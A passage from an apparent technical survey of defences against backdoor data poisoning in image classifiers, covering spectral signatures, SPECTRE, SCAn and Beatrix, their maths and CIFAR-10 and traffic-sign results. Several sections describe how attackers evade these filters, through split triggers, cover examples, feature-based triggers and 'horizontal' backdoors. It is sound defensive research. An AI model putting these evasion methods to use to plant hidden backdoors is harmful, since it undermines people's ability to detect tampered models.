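| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The last column shows the share of triggered images that a network trained without poison misclassifies as the target class. In all 36 runs, the retrained network's rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%, despite the loss of thousands of clean examples.

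The filter removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. It left more than ten in only three runs, all of which started with 250 poisoned images. The most left in any run was 57, in the attack on the bird class. These made up only about 1% of the images remaining in the class, too few to restore the backdoor when the researchers retrained the network.

In all three of those runs, the attack success rate before filtering was below 90%. A network that has only partly learned a trigger probably represents it less strongly, which would make the poisoned examples harder to find. Tran and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar results whenever the backdoor initially reached a success rate of about 90%, so their report provides little evidence about weaker backdoors.

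A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, noticed that it describes 250 poisoned images as enough for a working backdoor in one place and too few in another. Both descriptions fit the results in the table, where several attacks with 250 images passed the 90% mark but those on birds and cats fell short.

The same reviewer thought one dataset and one network were a narrow basis for general claims. The published paper also includes results for VGG, an older type of network. In 18 runs with 500 poisoned images each, the filter removed all the poisoned images 13 times and left at most 23 in the other five. It did less well when Hayase and colleagues tested it on nine further pairs of classes with a one-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images, removing between 195 and 491 of them, depending on the pair. The near-perfect results therefore depend on the choice of classes and trigger as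 well as on the number of poisoned images.

### How far apart the groups were

Tran and colleagues also measured how much the poison changed the spread of the representations in two of the attacks. They report the singular values of the centered representations. Each singular value is the standard deviation along one direction times the square root of the number of examples. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second from 892 to 1,031. Most of the extra variance appeared along a single direction, as the covariance formula predicts.

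The same measurements make it possible to check whether the lemma's condition held. The poison moved the mean of the bird class by 6.2 and that of the cat class by 7.3. Since this shift equals $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the distance between the clean and poisoned means was about 68 for birds and 81 for cats, assuming 500 poisoned images as in the accompanying plots. The largest standard deviation of the clean examples was about 16.9 for birds and 14.4 for cats. The groups were therefore about 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations apart, while the lemma requires 8.1 at this poisoned share. (A caption in the paper describes the figures as singular values of the covariance matrix instead, which would make the distances even smaller.)

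The filter worked even though the lemma did not guarantee it. Of 500 poisoned images, it left seven in the bird class and none in the cat class. The lemma covers every distribution with a given variance, including ones with many extreme values, and real representations probably have fewer of these. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes the 2018 work as demonstrating that its sufficient conditions hold in several natural scenarios. These measurements suggest instead that the filter can work even when those conditions are far from being met.

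### Why pixels and vector lengths are not enough

Tran and colleagues scored 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images by the length of each vector, its projection onto a random direction and its projection onto the top direction, first for the raw images and then for the representations. Only projection onto the top direction of the representations clearly separated the two groups.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes three of them, so the ordinary variation between clean images is much larger than the trigger's effect. The signal in the raw images remained too weak for detection even without the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger during training.

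Lengths work somewhat better on representations, but the two groups still overlap substantially. A vector's length combines its values in every direction, including thousands unrelated to the trigger, and a vector can change direction without becoming much longer. In the bird class, for example, the poison moved the mean by 6.2, but the mean's length only rose from 78.75 to 78.86 because the shift was almost at right angles to the mean.

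Projecting onto a random direction loses nearly all of the difference between the clean birds and the poisoned planes. The representations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically preserves about 1/64 of the distance between two points. The distance of 68 between the two groups would shrink to about 1.

### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma applies to any two groups of points that are far enough apart, but nothing guarantees that a trained network will separate poisoned and clean examples by that much. The lemma's link to real backdoors is the informal argument that networks amplify a trigger because it predicts the label so well.

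Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, provide some theoretical support for that argument in a much simpler model, a single artificial neuron that responds both to the input and to the square of the input's projection onto an adjustable direction. When they trained every part of this model on poisoned data, the overlap between the adjustable direction and the trigger reached 60% to 95% of its maximum.

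This adaptation also helps the attacker. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, a model with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the adaptive neuron needs one only about three times as strong. The analysis supports the idea that training turns a network toward the trigger, but it doesn't predict how far apart clean and poisoned representations will be in a deep network, so it can't show that the lemma's condition holds there.

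According to the University of Washington notes, a small top eigenvalue certifies that outliers have not moved the mean of the data very far. It does not rule out outliers, and poisoned examples whose representations have nearly the same mean as the clean ones would be hard to detect this way.

Tran and colleagues suggest that anyone designing an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or argue that training never creates them. But an attacker only needs to find one set of poisoned examples with a weak signature in the network under attack. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that the researchers had not tested an attacker who tries to evade the filter. Qi and colleagues later used adaptive poisons to show that such attacks are possible.

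### A class that contains both cats and dogs

The reviewers also asked what would happen if a clean class contained several distinct groups. One gave the example of a mammal class containing bears, dogs and cats. The top direction might then separate one animal from another, and the filter would remove clean images from the edges of the class.

In the published paper, Tran and colleagues merged the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into a single class called "pets" and added car images with a trigger, labelled as pets. The attacks succeeded 89.8% to 99.7% of the time before filtering. In all eight runs, the filter removed every poisoned image, and the success rate after retraining was at most 0.3%. They also tried the reverse attack, labelling triggered pets as cars. Here the filter left at most six poisoned images, and the backdoor again disappeared after retraining.

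This test is more demanding when the two merged groups lie farther apart. By the covariance formula, an even split of a clean class into two groups adds a quarter of the squared distance between them to the variance. To add as much, poison that makes up 10% of the class must lie 1.7 times as far from the clean examples as the two groups lie from each other, and poison that makes up 1% must lie five times as far. Cats and dogs were probably close together, because they look fairly similar and the network, as with the merged digits, no longer had to tell them apart. The experiments did not include merging two very different classes, such as cats and trucks.

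## SPECTRE and robust estimates of the clean data

As the number of poisoned images falls, the spectral signatures filter stops finding them well before the backdoor stops working. In the one-pixel experiments by Hayase and colleagues, which labelled trucks as deer, the filter missed all 125 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 63% of the time. With 62 poisoned images, the filter again missed them all, and the attack succeeded 33% of the time. The filter failed to remove a working backdoor when there were between roughly 64 and 256 poisoned images.

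Filtering may have helped the attacker. With 125 poisoned images, the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after the filter discarded only clean deer images. Hayase and colleagues trained each network only once, so part of that rise could be due to chance.

Their own filter, SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation), closes most of this gap. It estimates how the clean examples vary and then whitens the data, rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction.

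### Poison in a direction where clean examples vary little

The clean examples alone can determine the top direction. Suppose the clean representations have a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in another. Poison makes up 5% of the class and has the same spread, but its mean is shifted by 8 along the second direction. By the covariance formula, the shift adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 64, or 3.04, to the variance there:

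| | Variance in first direction | Variance in second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 9 | 1 |
| With the poison | 9 | 4.04 |
| With the poison, whitened by the clean covariance | 1 | 4.04 |
| With the poison, whitened by the covariance of all examples | 1 | 1 |

The poison lies eight standard deviations from the clean mean in the second direction, but the filter projects the examples onto the first, where the two groups overlap completely. Whitening by the clean covariance divides values along the first direction by 3 and leaves those along the second unchanged, so the second becomes the top direction. Whitening by the covariance of all the examples, poison included, gives the two directions equal variance.

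Hayase and colleagues found this pattern in real representations. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, the poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones along the top two directions. The two groups were separate in the plane that best divided them, where the representations varied less.

### Splitting the poison over several triggers

An attacker can weaken the signature further by using several triggers. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images into two or three groups and gave each group a pixel of a different color in a different place. At test time, they added all the pixels to the same image, which made the combined trigger stronger than any one pixel.

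If each trigger shifts the representations in its own direction, the extra variance is split between those directions. In the example above, two groups of 2.5% would each add about 1.6 to the variance in their own direction, instead of 3.04 in a single direction.

With 500 poisoned images, the top-direction filter removed 471 when the attack used one pixel, but only 172 with two pixels and 147 with three. After retraining, the two-pixel and three-pixel attacks still succeeded 91% and 97% of the time. Using more pixels did not weaken the attack at this size, since before filtering it succeeded 94% of the time with one pixel and 99% with two or three. Results with 125 images were erratic, at 63%, 11% and 62%.

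### From 4,096 dimensions to a few dozen

SPECTRE projects the representations of one class onto their top $k$ principal directions, where $k$ is at most about 100. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance, whitens the data, gives every example an outlier score and removes the highest-scoring ones. It removes as many examples from a class as the filter by Tran and colleagues does, but only from the class it identifies as the target. With a bound of 500, it therefore discards 750 images instead of 7,500.

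The projection is necessary because a class has too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix in the full representation space. In 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images. Projecting to 50 dimensions reduces the number of distinct entries to 1,275.

### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

Deleting the points farthest from the center would not be enough to protect the estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that a typical point from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions already lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, which is about 7 in 50 dimensions. An attacker could place 5% of the points 7 units from the mean, all in the same direction, and shift the mean by 0.35 without any of those points being unusually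 far away.

Such a group inflates the variance, and spectral signatures rely on this. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$ in some direction, those points lie an average of $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the true mean in that direction, so they contribute at least $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance around that mean. In the two-direction example, the poison moves the mean by 0.4 and so contributes at least 3.2.

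SPECTRE uses an estimator from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017). To estimate a mean when the clean variance is known to be 1 in every direction, the algorithm finds the direction in which all the points, clean and poisoned, vary most. If the variance in that direction is close to 1, the algorithm returns the ordinary mean. Otherwise it looks for a distance along that direction beyond which there are many more points than a Gaussian would produce, deletes those points and starts again. It may delete some clean points and leave outliers that barely affect the mean.

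The covariance needs a similar test on fourth powers, because it is an average of squares and products. For a Gaussian with mean zero, the average fourth power in any direction is three times the squared variance in that direction. A much larger value suggests that outliers have inflated the variance.

SPECTRE first pairs the examples, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and divides by $\sqrt{2}$, which cancels the mean and preserves the covariance. In the two-direction example, 9.5% of random pairs contain one clean and one poisoned example. The variance of the differences in the second direction is again 4.04, but their average fourth power is about 119, compared with 49 for a Gaussian with that variance. The algorithm deletes the points responsible for the excess and repeats the test.

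If the clean data is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ satisfies

$$\big\lVert I-\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\big\rVert_F = O\big(\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

with a probability of at least 9/10. The left side is zero when the estimate is perfect. The error bound depends on the share of corrupt points and not on the number of dimensions, but the theorem requires a sample of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimating the mean takes only about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples once the covariance is known.

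For 50 dimensions and 5% poison, $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is a million, about 200 times the size of a CIFAR-10 class. The theorem explains why the method is reasonable but probably doesn't guarantee that it works here. In practice the estimator seems to need less data. In an experiment with 100 dimensions and 5% noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues estimated the covariance from 20,000 points almost as accurately as from the clean points alone.

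Under the Gaussian assumption, genuine but rare examples can also fail the test. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran the estimator on genetic data from Europeans with added noise. It removed most of the noise but also some real people from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset. If the estimator discarded an unusual group of clean deer images, it would underestimate the variance in their direction, and whitening would then make them look even more unusual.

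### Quantum entropy scores

After whitening, the defender could score each example by its squared projection onto the top direction or by its squared length. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) points out that each score misses some outliers. The projection misses a group that lies at right angles to the top direction, and the length misses a group that shares a direction but is no farther from the center than other points.

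Their quantum entropy (QUE) score is a compromise that gives more weight to directions with more variance. Hayase and colleagues use a variation of it. Let $\tilde h_i$ be a whitened representation and $\tilde\Sigma$ the average of $\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^\top$ over the whole class, poison included. The score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q_\alpha \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right)$$

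where $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is the variance in the top direction. At $\alpha = 0$ every direction has the same weight, so the score is the squared length divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows toward infinity, only the top direction counts. Dong and colleagues derived the weights by maximizing the variance they capture plus an entropy term that rewards spreading them over many directions. The name comes from that term, which physicists use for quantum states.

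SPECTRE uses $\alpha = 4$, which gives the top direction a weight of $e^4$, or about 55, and a direction with the normal variance of 1 a weight of 1. A direction with half as much excess variance as the top one has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7. If two triggers produce equally strong top directions among 50, and the other 48 have normal variance, the two receive about 70% of the total weight, split evenly. A score based on the top direction alone would use only one of them.

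Hayase and colleagues counted how many poisoned images remained with each type of score:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Left by squared length | Left by QUE with α = 4 | Left by top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The top direction did badly even on the simple one-pixel attack. The poisoned images varied widely in many directions, which pulled the top direction about 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. When the attack used only 62 images and three pixels, the signature was concentrated in one direction, and measuring length diluted it with ordinary variation in all the other directions.

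### Choosing the dimension and the class

No fixed value of $k$ worked for every attack. If $k$ is too small, the projection can leave out the direction that separates the poison. If it is too large, the projection includes directions in which clean examples have heavy tails, which distort the covariance estimate. One clean-label attack with 500 images required a $k$ of at most 55, while a two-pixel attack with 31 images required at least 85.

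SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values for $k$. For each one, it removes the suspicious examples, computes the covariance of the rest, whitens the entire class with that covariance, and calculates the average QUE score. If the removed examples were the poison, the covariance describes clean data, and the poisoned examples score very high when the entire class is scored. The filter chooses the $k$ with the highest average.

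Across the attacks tested, this procedure removed an average of 98.2% of the poisoned images and at least 87.1% in every case. Always using 20 dimensions removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case. Choosing the best $k$ with knowledge of the poisoned images would have removed 98.6%.

The filter finds the target class by running the same procedure on each class and choosing the one with the highest average score. Hayase and colleagues report that it chose correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%. But it always chooses a class, so it would discard images even from an unpoisoned dataset. It also assumes there is only one target class.

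### Results by attack and number of poisoned images

The main experiments used trucks labelled as deer and the same type of network as Tran and colleagues. Besides pixels, the researchers tried a faint wave pattern across the whole image, and a version that split the poison between horizontal and vertical waves. For a fair comparison, they also applied the top-direction filter only to the target class:

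| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Removed by top-direction filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 500 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 122 | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 59 | 0.0% |
| Two pixels | 250 | 88.8% | 9 | 237 | 0.2% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 486 | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 0 | 122 | 0.0% |
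| One wave | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 493 | 0.4% |
| One wave | 62 | 74.4% | 0 | 62 | 0.1% |
| Two waves | 125 | 88.1% | 0 | 124 | 0.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images was between 92.5% and 93.5% throughout. With 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none of the pixel or wave poison, but each of those attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

SPECTRE also did well on the clean-label attacks of Turner and colleagues, removing every poisoned image whenever the attack success rate was above 10%. In one of these attacks, 62 distorted deer images with a patch in each corner gave a success rate of 85.6%, and the top-direction filter found none of them.

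The researchers also compared SPECTRE with activation clustering, which usually removed less than half of the pixel and wave poison. They specified which cluster contained more poison, but the filter removed only a random sample from that cluster, with the same limit on the number of images. Deleting the whole cluster, as Chen and colleagues (2018) propose, could have removed more poison but also more clean images.

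In all these experiments, the defender's bound was the exact number of poisoned images. Removing more images than that made little difference, because nearly all the poisoned images were at the top of the ranking.

### Why the covariance estimate has to be robust

To test the value of each step, Hayase and colleagues repeated the experiments without whitening, and then with whitening by the ordinary covariance of all the examples. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed. (The counts for the full method differ slightly from those in the main results.)

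| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| One wave | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two waves | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Ordinary whitening often helps but sometimes does worse than no whitening. It gives every direction the same variance, so the score can no longer give extra weight to the direction of the poison. The poisoned examples it still found probably had unusually long vectors.

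*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a mathematical example. In this example, the clean examples have the same large variance in every direction except one, where they vary very little. The attacker places all the poison a short distance along that direction.

Without whitening, the top direction is almost at right angles to the poison, which ends up near the center of the projected data. The filter then removes only clean examples, which increases the poisoned share. With ordinary whitening, all directions have equal variance, so the top direction is effectively random and, in high dimensions, also nearly at right angles to the poison. This shows that both methods can fail, although it doesn't show that they fail on typical data.

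The same work proves that the robust version succeeds under certain conditions. It assumes that the clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian and that, after whitening by the clean covariance, the variance of the poison is at most $\xi < 1$ in every direction. Let $\rho$ be the distance between the two means after that whitening, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share. For any chosen exponent $m$, if the sample is large enough and

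$$\rho \ge c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi}$$

then the poisoned share after filtering is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^m$, with a probability of at least 9/10. The constants depend only on $m$. With $m = 3$, for example, the bound falls by a factor of 1,000 when the initial share falls by a factor of 10.

The proof follows the two-direction example. Robust whitening makes the variance of the clean data close to 1 in every direction, so the shift between the means determines the top direction. Few Gaussian points from either group then fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

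As poison becomes rarer, this condition tightens much less than the one in the lemma by Tran and colleagues. When the poisoned share falls from 10% to 1%, the required distance between the groups grows by a factor of about 3.2 in their lemma, but by at most about 1.4 here. However, this result relies on the Gaussian assumption and requires an even larger sample, of order $d^2/\varepsilon^3$. The proof also covers only the score based on the top direction, not the one with $\alpha = 4$ that SPECTRE uses.

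### Attacks that SPECTRE missed

Hayase and colleagues concluded that SPECTRE succeeded in all the regimes they tested, but their appendix, which covers nine other pairs of classes, contains clear failures. With one pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 493 poisoned images for every pair when there were 500, and at least 118 when there were 125. With three pixels and 125 poisoned images, it removed between 0 and 122, and at most one for three of the pairs.

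In one of those cases, dogs labelled as cats, the attack succeeded 53% of the time before filtering and 67% afterwards. Larger attacks also sometimes survived. When the researchers labelled 500 planes as trucks, SPECTRE removed 374 of them, but the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. They suspect that the network merges the clean and poisoned representations at an earlier layer for these pairs, but did not test this.

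SPECTRE may also choose the wrong class. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), it removed none of the poison from three existing attacks and only 0.1% of the clean examples. The top-direction filter, which removes examples from every class, removed 71% to 98% of the same poison, along with 17.8% of the clean examples. If SPECTRE picked the wrong class each time, that would explain the difference. SPECTRE also removed none of the study's adaptive poison.

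*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tested SPECTRE on backdoors that an attacker plants by changing only the labels. In one attack, the filter had to remove 20% of every class to catch 90% of the poisoned images. Of the 10,000 images it removed, 8,555 were clean.

Even a small amount of missed poison can matter if training never stops. Wang and colleagues adapted SPECTRE to federated learning, where it filtered the participants' contributions in every round. When 3% of participants were malicious, some poison still got through, and on handwritten characters the attack success rate approached 100% over 12,000 rounds. The other defenses they tested failed in the same way.

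Shadow learning trains a second network on the filtered contributions and stops training before that network can learn the backdoor. The main network handles most inputs, but when it predicts the target class, the second network's prediction is used instead. On CIFAR-10 with 15% malicious participants, this reduced the attack success rate to 1.4%, compared with 75.8% for SPECTRE alone.

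## Comparing classes with one another: SCAn and Beatrix

SPECTRE has to estimate how clean examples vary using a class that may itself contain poison. The other classes can help. If speed-limit signs and yield signs vary in lighting and angle in much the same way, a defender can estimate normal variation from many classes together and then check whether each class fits the pattern. Tang and colleagues found that a simple attack defeated activation clustering, and then used this idea in a filter called the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn).

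### Cover examples and source-specific triggers

The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) uses cover examples to limit a trigger to one source class. On German traffic signs with 2% poisoned examples, raising the share of cover examples from 0.1% to 1% reduced the trigger's success rate on other classes from 12.1% to 4.7%. Its success rate on the source class barely changed, going from 97% to 98%.

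When the training data includes cover examples, the network has to detect a stop sign as well as the sticker. Its representation of a poisoned example therefore depends on both the source class and the trigger.

Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its top two principal components. The poisoned examples formed a separate group when the attack used no cover examples, but overlapped with the clean ones when the attack included cover examples.

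The overlap made activation clustering unreliable. The researchers tested it on 1,376 networks, covering all 43 possible target classes and 32 triggers for each. A silhouette threshold low enough to flag 95% of the poisoned classes also flagged 77.5% of the clean ones. With source-agnostic triggers, it flagged no clean classes. The researchers argue that spectral signatures would fail for the same reason, but do not report the results.

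Cover examples can also weaken the attack. In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested a source-specific attack on face recognition that used sunglasses as the trigger. When they tuned it so that it never misfired on other people, it succeeded only 48.7% of the time. They raised this to 86.1% by putting faint sunglasses on the poisoned pictures and opaque ones on the cover pictures, then using opaque ones to trigger the backdoor. Some later attacks use cover examples with source-agnostic triggers, only to make the poison harder to detect.

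### Identity and variation

SCAn treats the representation $r$ of an image in class $t$ as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The identity $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in the class. The variation $\varepsilon$ covers everything that differs between images of the same class, such as lighting, pose or facial expression. The shared-variation assumption is that $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every clean class and among the clean examples of the target class. The clean classes then form clouds of points that have the same shape but different locations, and a poisoned class contains two such clouds.

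The defender needs to know how the representations are spread. Tang and colleagues assume that the identity and variation parts of a representation both follow Gaussian distributions with mean zero. The covariance matrix $S_\mu$ describes how the identities differ between classes, and $S_\varepsilon$ describes how images vary within a class.

The defender sees only the sum of the two parts, so SCAn estimates both matrices from a clean reference set by expectation-maximization. It uses the current estimates to calculate the likely identity of each class and the likely variation of each image, then recalculates the matrices from those results and repeats.

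If each representation is a single number and a class has $m$ clean images with average $\bar r$, the first step estimates the identity as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{m S_\mu}{m S_\mu + S_\varepsilon}\,\bar r$$

With $S_\mu = 4$, $S_\varepsilon = 1$ and ten images, the estimate is 40/41 of the average. With one image it is 4/5, because some of that image's distance from zero is probably variation.

### Splitting a class in two

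SCAn next tries to divide each class of the training set into two groups with identities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance $S_\varepsilon$. It assigns the examples to groups at random, estimates the two identities and calculates the direction that best separates them:

$$v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

It then projects every example onto $v$, assigns it to the group whose projected identity is closer, and repeats the calculation until the groups stop changing.

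Multiplying by $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which clean images vary little. Suppose the two identities differ by 3 in each of two directions, and clean images have a variance of 9 in the first and 1 in the second. Then $v$ is (1/3, 3), so the second direction gets nine times the weight of the first.

Two groups can therefore overlap along the top principal components and still separate along $v$. The TaCT examples that SCAn finds differ from the clean ones in directions that activation clustering largely discards.

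This step is nearly the same as whitening the data with the clean covariance and then running k-means. Unlike SPECTRE, SCAn estimates that covariance from verified images of many classes, so the poison in the target class can't distort the estimate.

### The test for each class

A clean class also splits into two groups, so SCAn has to test whether the split means anything. Its likelihood-ratio test compares how well one Gaussian and two Gaussians fit the class:

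$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the identity of the whole class and $\mu_j$ is the identity of the group that contains $r$. The score is high if the examples lie much closer to their group's identity than to the class's identity.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, simplify this expression for a class with $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ poisoned examples that SCAn has separated correctly:

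$$J_t = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2$$

$D$ is the distance between the two identities, measured in standard deviations of the clean variation. The score therefore depends on both the amount of poison and its distance from the clean examples.

SCAn compares the scores across classes using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

$$J_t^* = \frac{|J_t-\operatorname{median}(J)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{MAD}(J)}$$

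The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation for Gaussian data. SCAn treats a class as poisoned if $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.39. Suppose five classes score 3,100, 3,200, 3,250, 3,300 and 9,000. The median is 3,250 and the MAD is 50, so the last class has a $J^*$ of about 78 and the first has a $J^*$ of about 2. The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the poisoned class would inflate both.

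Small amounts of poison are hard to detect with this test. Splitting a Gaussian class of 5,000 clean images down the middle gives a score of about 3,200. By the formula above, 500 poisoned images must lie at least 2.6 standard deviations from the clean ones to exceed that score, and 50 must lie about 8 standard deviations away.

### Results and the clean data they require

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering, using 1,000 clean images for SCAn. The table shows the share of clean classes that each method flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch a given share of the poisoned classes:

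| Dataset | Poisoned classes caught | Activation clustering, source-agnostic | Activation clustering, TaCT | SCAn, source-agnostic | SCAn, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 95% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 0.15% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0% | 21.1% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 0% | 47.8% | 0% | 0% |

SCAn also found the TaCT target class with each of four triggers on ImageNet and on MegaFace, a large collection of faces. In these tests, the $J^*$ of the target class was orders of magnitude higher than that of the clean classes.

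These attacks used a lot of poison. On traffic signs, the attack added 800 poisoned images to a single class, and the average class has about 900 images. On ImageNet, 2% of the training set would be about 25,600 images, or 20 times the size of an average class. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks in which poison makes up a small share of the target class.

Choosing the thresholds in the table also requires knowing which classes are poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know this and would have to use the fixed cutoff. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested SCAn with its published settings on 100 poisoned datasets for each task. It detected an ordinary source-specific attack in only 64% of the CIFAR-10 datasets and 61% of the traffic-sign datasets.

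For the ImageNet and MegaFace tests, the clean set was 10% as large as the whole dataset. Tang and colleagues found that a clean set of 0.3% could be enough, and that SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. On traffic signs, 0.3% is about 118 images, fewer than three per class. That many images can give only a rough estimate of $S_\varepsilon$, which has more than 131,000 distinct entries because the traffic-sign network's representations have 512 dimensions. In 2026, Yang and colleagues gave SCAn 30 clean images per class, and it failed to identify the class poisoned by TaCT on any of three datasets.

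An attacker can also poison several classes at once, which raises the scores that SCAn uses for comparison. With 1% clean data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. With 18% clean data, it could handle 21 targets among the 43 traffic signs. The median rule fails when more than half of the classes are poisoned, but on ImageNet, that many backdoors also reduced the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

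### Classes that vary in different ways

The shared-variation assumption is most plausible for faces and traffic signs, since anyone can smile or turn their head and any sign can be in shadow. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 review, describes SCAn as specific to image classification tasks of this kind. The assumption is less plausible for CIFAR-10, because pictures of frogs and pictures of trucks vary in largely different ways. SCAn still did well on CIFAR-10 in the original tests, so a rough match may be enough when there are many poisoned examples.

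Clean classes that contain distinct groups are a bigger problem. Suppose a clean class of 5,000 images consists of two equal groups whose identities are four standard deviations apart. By the formula for $J$, its score is 20,000. A class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, separated by the same distance, scores only about 7,300. On MegaFace, Tang and colleagues found that classes for people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, although still well below the poisoned ones.

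Unequal class sizes can also distort the comparison, because scores grow with the number of images. A Gaussian class of 1,000 clean images scores about 640 when split in half, while one of 5,000 scores about 3,200. If most classes are small, a large clean class may look like an outlier. If the sizes vary widely, the MAD increases and a small poisoned class may go unnoticed.

### Hiding poison in the shared variation

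Tang and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about SCAn and tries to estimate $S_\varepsilon$ by training similar networks. They trained 100 networks on the same data from different random starting points. The differences between the resulting matrices were about as large as the matrices themselves, so they concluded that an attacker could not estimate $S_\varepsilon$ accurately.

This probably overstates the difficulty. Two networks can arrange the same clusters along different axes, which changes $S_\varepsilon$ but not $J$. An attacker only needs poison that produces a low $J$.

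The researchers also tried to lower $J^*$ directly by adjusting the trigger in small steps and training a new network each time. $J^*$ had not fallen meaningfully after 10,000 steps, which took a month on two graphics processors.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, got past SCAn with a backdoor that depends on both a trigger and an ordinary feature that appears in every class. For example, a white square changes the network's answer for any traffic sign, but only if it is raining in the picture. SCAn treats rain as part of the variation shared across classes. With a clean set 10% as large as the dataset, SCAn missed 62.2% of the poisoned traffic-sign datasets, 71.8% of those made from celebrity faces and 90.3% of those made from handwritten digits.

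The researchers suggest two reasons: the backdoor is entangled with the shared variation, and it doesn't depend on the source class. They didn't test the two separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

Wang, Gao and colleagues instead made the trigger from features of the target class. If the target is "horse", they copy an important region from horse pictures onto the poisoned images, so that the network represents the poisoned images more like real horses. SCAn detected this attack in 3% of the CIFAR-10 datasets and none of the traffic-sign datasets. However, the attack adds a term to the network's training objective, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do. Their combination of faint and opaque triggers does not require changing the objective, and SCAn detected it in 35% of the CIFAR-10 datasets and 31% of the traffic-sign datasets.

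### What the averages miss

SCAn compares the average representations of two groups, but clean and poisoned examples can have the same average. Beatrix, a filter by Ma, Wang and colleagues, also measures which features are active together.

Many layers of an image network produce a set of channels, each of which records how strongly one learned feature responds at different positions in the image. Suppose there are two channels and two positions:

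| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
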